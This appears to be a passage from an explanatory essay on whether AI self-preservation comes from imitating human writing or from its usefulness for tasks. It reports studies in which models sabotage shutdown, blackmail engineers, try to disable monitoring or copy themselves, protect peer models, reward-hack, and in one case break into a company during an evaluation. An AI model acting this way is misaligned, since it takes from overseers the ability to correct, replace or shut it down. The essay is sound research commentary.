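Agents trained in this way scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an online summary updated in October 2026, reports that in grids they had not seen before, they were also 11 or 17 per cent more useful than ordinarily trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. In these grids, at least, removing the preference for longer runs did not reduce performance.

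This supports Drexler's view that better training can counter self-preserving behaviour when it arises from particular conditions. But these agents moved around small grids and could affect when a run ended only through objects the experimenters provided. The method also removes only one reason for resisting shutdown, the chance to gain more from a longer run. It might not remove a habit the agent learned for some other reason.

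### Learning about death without dying

A newborn animal can inherit a fear of a danger that killed other members of its species, but an agent that starts from nothing has to discover the danger. In another of Leike and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to cross an island, and stepping into the water broke it and ended the run. Both kinds of agent learned the task, but each went into the water more than 100 times during training.

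The agents could learn from these deaths only because training started a new run after each one and kept what the network had learned. Martin and colleagues show that without restarts, a version of their ideal agent that has to discover how its world works can become more confident that this world is safe every time it survives a risk. This happens because only its own death could prove otherwise, and it learns nothing after dying.

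Even with restarts, an agent may learn little from dying. If rewards are rare, a run that ends in death and a run spent wandering around may both earn nothing, so training favors neither. Sanchez (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, addressed this by adding an artificial form of fear, modelled on the early development of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. In a simulated street scene, the agent learned to avoid situations that would end the run. This is not a fair test of whether self-preservation arises by itself, because Sanchez built the fear in. But that it seemed worth adding is a reminder that agents do not automatically learn to avoid death.

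An agent that learns to avoid a danger in one setting may not avoid it in another. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. Both kinds failed badly, and some agents ran straight at the lava. They had learned a safe route without learning to avoid lava in general.

The same may be true of the agent that learned to disable its off switch. Omohundro's chess robot would protect itself from an unfamiliar switch because it could predict what the switch would do. The A2C agent learned to use one button in one warehouse, after many runs in which it had frozen. An experimenter would have to move the button or give the agent a different kind of switch to find out whether it had learned anything more general.

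## What do language models show, given that they learn from human writing?

Language models did not evolve, but they learn mostly from text written by people, who did. Evidence from these models is therefore confounded, meaning that two possible causes occur together and either could explain the result. The agents trained in grids and games had no human data, so their habits could not come from imitation. A language model's resistance to shutdown could come from reasoning that staying on would help it finish its task, or from following a pattern in human writing.

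A language model can imitate attempts to survive without having a goal that survival would serve. Suppose the training text contains thousands of scenes in which a prisoner learns that he will die at dawn, and in most of them he pleads, bargains or tries to escape. Training on these scenes leads the model to give those continuations a high probability. Someone later connects the model to an email account and describes a machine that learns it will be shut down at five o'clock. Pleading and bargaining may still be the most likely continuation, and the email program sends whatever the model writes.

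Selection gave people a fear of death, people wrote about it, and language models learned from what they wrote. Drexler calls this route mimicry and writes in *The Resource Frame* that language models "echo the biological ancestry of their training data". The argument that an AI won't try to preserve itself because it did not evolve therefore fails as a forecast of behaviour, even where staying on is of no use to the AI.

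People have also written a great deal about machines that resist being shut down. A model could learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, without copying how humans behave. Which source it learned from matters to developers because they can find and remove much of the text about AI, but concern for survival appears in nearly everything people write.

Drexler describes learned patterns as "contextual and modifiable in ways that foundational drives aren't". If he is right, small changes in the situation should often switch the behaviour off, and further training should weaken it.

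### Tests that supply a goal

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied OpenAI's model o1 in December 2024. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave o1 a strong goal and let it find internal messages about a plan to replace it. In about 2 per cent of runs, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement, and in about 5 per cent it tried to disable the system that monitored it. In a separate test, where its assigned goal conflicted with what the user wanted, o1 secretly altered its results to suit the goal in 19 per cent of runs.

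Critics complained that the prompt ordered o1 to pursue its goal at all costs. When Apollo left out that order, attempts to disable the monitoring fell from about 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The order therefore accounted for more than 80 per cent of the attempts, at least for this behaviour and in these conditions.

Apollo's results suggest that o1 resisted replacement mainly because of its instructions, and partly because doing so was useful for its goal. The results do not rule out imitation, since a machine that discovers a plan to replace it and fights back is a familiar plot, and an order to succeed at all costs makes the test more like that plot. According to Chin, Apollo said the tests measured what o1 could do, not what it tended to do.

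In a better-known test in May 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional firm, where it learned from emails that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers left the model no real options except to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. In most runs, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and a planner that looks further ahead has more reason to resist replacement.

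A month later, Anthropic published a larger study, "Agentic Misalignment", which covered 16 models from several companies. Most of them turned to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed the less harmful options. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Opus 4. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

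The study varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately, and either could be enough to cause harmful behaviour. That is hard to explain by usefulness alone. A model that faces replacement but whose goal is safe has little to gain by resisting, like the coffee robot whose backup will finish the job. Blackmail in that situation suggests imitation, or that the model separately values continuing to exist. If only the model's goal is under threat, blackmail may protect the goal, but it cannot be self-preservation. Neither comparison fully separates these explanations. A model might doubt that its replacement would do the job as well, and every version of the scenario resembles the opening of a thriller, so the model could be imitating fiction in any of them.

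Boudry regards the blackmail as role-play. But Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This complicates Boudry's view, because an actor who knows that a scene is fictional usually feels freer to play the villain. However, safety training may have taught Claude to behave especially well in anything that looks like a test, which would produce the same difference whether Claude was playing a role or carrying out a plan.

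### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research used a plainer scenario, without an affair or a villain, in which it gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply. It still interfered in 7 of 100 runs when the researchers told it to "allow yourself to be shut down".

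Palisade later extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, reports that resistance reached 97 per cent in some conditions despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Models from different companies behaved very differently. Chin says xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time after Palisade strengthened the instruction to comply.

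Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find the cause. The researchers built five versions of a similar test and ran the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model 1,000 times on each.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
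| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt by Gemini to hand in its answers early. The 7 per cent in the first row therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent.

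In the last row, the model has already finished its task, so staying on would not help with it. Resistance disappeared, as we would expect if the model had been resisting in order to finish. The fourth row makes the scene more dramatic, which should bring out pleas and defiance in a model that is imitating stories about death, but neither appeared. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

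These results favour the explanation that the models resisted because continuing was useful for their task and the instructions did not make clear which order took priority. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. The results also count against a strong wish to survive for its own sake. They cannot rule out a weak one, as the researchers accept, because a clear instruction may outweigh it. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs also does not show that it never happens. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases.

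Another possibility is that Gemini treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. In the first version, this idea appeared in its reasoning in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply. In the second version, where it failed less often, the idea appeared in 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs.

One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the models do recognize that avoiding shutdown would help with their tasks, but give priority to explicit instructions. On that view, a model's obedience to a clear instruction does not show that the instrumental reasoning was absent. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general form, where reinforcement learning has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow form, together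 with instruction following, was enough to explain everything the team had seen.

The commenter answered that the narrow form was what worried him. It is the reasoning of Russell's coffee robot, and it is enough to refute the claim that AI will not protect itself because it did not evolve. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a model with only the narrow form will stop resisting once the task is done, while a model with the general form may continue.

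One Palisade finding fits less easily with the DeepMind account. According to Chin, models resisted shutdown more when the researchers told them they would never run again. This could be imitation, since the message makes shutdown sound more like death. It could also be planning, because a model that will run again later might still get the chance to finish its task. DeepMind's researchers mentioned deletion only together with a clear order to comply, so their experiment does not show how models would respond to the threat without that order. In a better test, researchers would tell a model that it will never run again after its task is finished.

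Chin describes another possible origin, suggested by Palisade's researchers. Developers train models on maths and programming by rewarding correct final answers, which may teach the models to get around obstacles to an answer. This habit would not depend on human stories or on any calculation about shutdown. It would also disappear when the task ended, so we can't use the DeepMind results to tell it apart from planning.

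In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR said the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, so these agents, too, seem to have been concerned with the task rather than with survival.

### Survival when nobody sets a task

If nobody gives a model a goal, it has no task that surviving would help it complete. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* tested language-model agents in a simulated world, on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions listed the available actions but did not tell the agents to survive or to do anything else.

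In one experiment, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini could reproduce by using up 150 units of their resources. They did so readily, and the population grew exponentially. Reproduction can help show where a behaviour came from because, like a courtship display, it serves very few aims apart from passing on genes. These agents had no genes, and their offspring did not help them with anything. This suggests that they reproduced because they were imitating human writing, rather than because reproducing was useful to them.

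But the prompt may also have encouraged the agents to reproduce. Reproduction was one of only a few available actions, and each agent's status report listed its parent and descendants. An agent that simply tried every available action would also have had offspring. The researchers could test this by replacing the word "reproduce" with a meaningless one and describing the action as using 150 units to create another agent.

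In the experiment with two starving agents, GPT-4o often attacked, but five of the eight models never did under the standard prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. The grid had no food, so killing the other agent could only postpone death unless help arrived. Some attackers apologised, and one told its victim, "No hard feelings." Sending a message used a unit of energy, which a starving agent that was planning ahead should have saved. An apology before a killing looks much more like human fiction than calculation, although the required answer format included a space for a message.

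The researchers attribute the attacks to human writing, which they describe as full of survival-oriented reasoning. That may explain why any of the models attacked, but not why GPT-4o did and the later GPT-4.1 did not, since both learned from huge amounts of human text. Something else, such as the later stages of training, must account for that difference.

The same researchers tested whether agents would risk death for a task. They told each agent to collect treasure to the north, sometimes by a safe route and sometimes across poison. GPT-4o obeyed in every safe run but in only a third of the dangerous ones. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed into the poison every time, which a fixed survival instinct should have prevented.

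GPT-4o's retreat is not clear evidence of such an instinct either. The instructions warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon". If GPT-4o expected to die before reaching the treasure, going on would not have completed the task. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to promise the agent enough time to collect the treasure before it died. An agent aiming only to complete the task would then go on.

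A 2026 simulation with newer models also produced very different results for different models. Euronews (2026) reports that the agents had to earn energy and could die if they ran out of it or if their council voted for their death. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini committed only two crimes, but they didn't do what was needed to stay alive, and all died within seven days. Agents based on Grok 4.1 committed 183 crimes in four days before they all died. Those based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash committed more than 680 in 15 days.

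GPT-5 Mini also learned from human writing, and its agents died, so learning from human writing does not guarantee that an agent will keep itself alive. But the agents may have lacked the skill to survive, not just the inclination. We can infer little about survival from the crime counts, since Grok's agents were often violent or dishonest and still died.

Models sometimes protect each other as well. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. This is hard to explain as self-preservation, and it isn't kin selection, since the models share no genes. The researchers suggest that models may have learned the pattern from people, who protect their families and sometimes strangers. They also mention a general reluctance to harm other agents, which could come from human writing or from training in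 good behaviour. A model might also protect another because it is useful, if it could help with the task.

### Where the blackmail came from

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers went back to the blackmail test to look for the cause. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
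- Other training, such as training to improve Claude's abilities, had produced it as a side effect.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text.

They now think the behaviour was largely due to a gap in Claude's safety training. At the time, most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, with no cases in which the model acted on its own through tools such as email. They suggest that Claude took the test for the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a bolder statement from the company, which traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

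In a related test, which gave the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The stakes and options were the same, so the usefulness of the bad behavior cannot explain the difference. The model seems to have been working out how a particular character would act. But the new name may only have weakened the effect of safety training, which had taught the model how "Claude" behaves. If so, the experiment shows what restrained the model, but not whether its underlying motive came from stories or from planning.

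Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on new text written by other models, before the usual chat training. Some of the text discussed Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have, and the rest was fiction about AIs that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the text was not about blackmail.

This is impressive as a remedy but weaker as evidence about the cause. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Likewise, good stories could restrain a model even if its blackmail came from planning rather than from bad stories. To show that bad stories caused the behaviour, someone would have to remove them from the training text and see whether the blackmail disappeared.

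Anthropic's other evidence comes from putting a smaller model through a reduced version of the later stages of training. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly. If that training had been the source, the behaviour should have increased. However, the reduced version concentrated on safety data, so it is a weak test of Palisade's suggestion that rewards for correct maths and code teach models to get around obstacles.

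A tendency to blackmail that came from the original text also need not have come from imitating stories. A model learns about planning from the same text, including that a dead man can't finish his novel and that a machine without power does no work. It could use this knowledge to conclude that blackmail would keep it running. Kutasov and colleagues have good evidence about when in training the tendency arose, but they haven't shown whether it arose from imitation or because blackmail is useful.

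Mao goes further, arguing that current models "do not independently derive instrumental goals from terminal values" (final goals) and that their self-preservation is most likely a statistical pattern from human text. Gemini's reasoning in the DeepMind experiment is evidence against this, since it repeatedly connected the shutdown to the unfinished task. A model's written reasons are not always the cause of its behaviour, but here Gemini's behaviour changed with the task as those reasons would predict.

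Imitation and usefulness can also work together. People in books take precautions when they have something to lose and relax when the danger has passed. A model that imitates their reasoning, and not just their actions, will take precautions when they are useful, much as a planner does. It then makes little sense to ask which of the two produced the behaviour, because the model learned from humans how to reason about means and ends, and its situation gave it a reason to resist.

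### Changing what the training text says about AI

The most direct test of imitation is to train models from scratch on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AIs that misbehaved, and the other's described AIs that considered misbehaving and decided against it.

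The researchers then asked each model which of two actions an AI assistant would take in each of thousands of situations. In one situation, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. One action was always harmful but offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

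| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The harmful action was equally useful for every model, so the differences between the models must come from their training text or from chance variation between training runs. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run for each kind of text, but the largest differences are too big to dismiss easily. These results are the best evidence so far that what people write about AI affects how an AI behaves.

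Still, with two options, a model guessing at random would choose the harmful one half the time. The 45 per cent for ordinary text and the 51 per cent after the researchers added stories of misbehaviour are both close to that, so neither shows a strong tendency to choose power or survival. These small models may not have learned a firm pattern for how an AI would behave until the researchers supplied one.

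The second row is harder to explain as guessing. With most of the text about AI removed, the model chose the harmful action well below half the time, even though it was trained on an enormous amount of text by and about people who wanted to live. In this test, human concern with survival did not produce a general preference for self-serving actions by AIs. Text about AI raised the rate. However, the questions also covered flattery and deception, so the totals do not measure the model's answers to questions about shutdown alone.

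Adding stories of misbehaviour had surprisingly little effect. In situations the documents did not cover, the rate stayed at 40 per cent. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. Afterwards, the model trained on the extra stories misbehaved less than the model trained on ordinary text. This may be because training on many clear examples of bad behaviour makes it easier for a model to learn to avoid it.

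The good examples had a more lasting effect. After the further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues measured choices in written scenarios, because models of this size cannot carry out long tasks with tools. They also did not vary how useful the harmful action was. Their experiment shows that imitation can greatly change how often a model chooses the harmful action, but not how much of the remaining rate depends on usefulness. To find that out, they would have to vary the situations as well as the training text, so that avoiding shutdown sometimes helped the AI and sometimes didn't.

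Text can also change what a model learns from rewards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments by MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. A likely explanation is that a model that learns to cheat also takes on the other traits that human writing gives to cheats. If so, rewarding one narrow habit could lead a model to adopt self-preservation as part of a role, even though nobody rewarded self-preservation and it served no purpose.

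### Training the behaviour away

Drexler's claim that learned patterns can be changed has held up fairly well. Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its test.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a situation very similar to the tests and did nothing wrong. This reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. If the model had simply been copying the most likely action in a familiar scene, the first set of examples should have had a larger effect. The model seems to have relied on a broader picture of what sort of character it was playing.

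Success in one test does not show that the tendency is gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. Chin adds that Anthropic later found other harmful behaviour in tests of its models, including secretly tampering with code and helping with fraud.

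Mao proposes to go further and train models to be indifferent to their own continuation. He defines indifference with an equation:

*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)

Here *s* and *s*′ are two states of the world that differ only in whether the AI is running. *U* is how much the AI values each state, and *G* is how far each state achieves the AI's final goal. Under this equation, the AI values its own operation only for what it adds to the goal. The coffee robot meets this condition and still has a reason to disable its off switch.

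Training away the human pattern would therefore not remove a planner's reason to protect itself. Mao addresses this with a separate constraint that forbids the AI from treating its own existence as something it can change to reach a goal, but his experiments do not test it. He trained a model on 500 artificial examples and found that its writing sounded more accepting of an ending, which is not evidence of what the model would do if someone tried to switch it off.

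A model's idea of itself may also change as it becomes more capable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports the concern of Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that imitation could become a much bigger problem when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman. People have written about both helpful and dangerous assistants, but their stories about superhuman machines are far darker. A model that behaves well because it has learned how assistants act might behave differently once it no longer sees itself as one.
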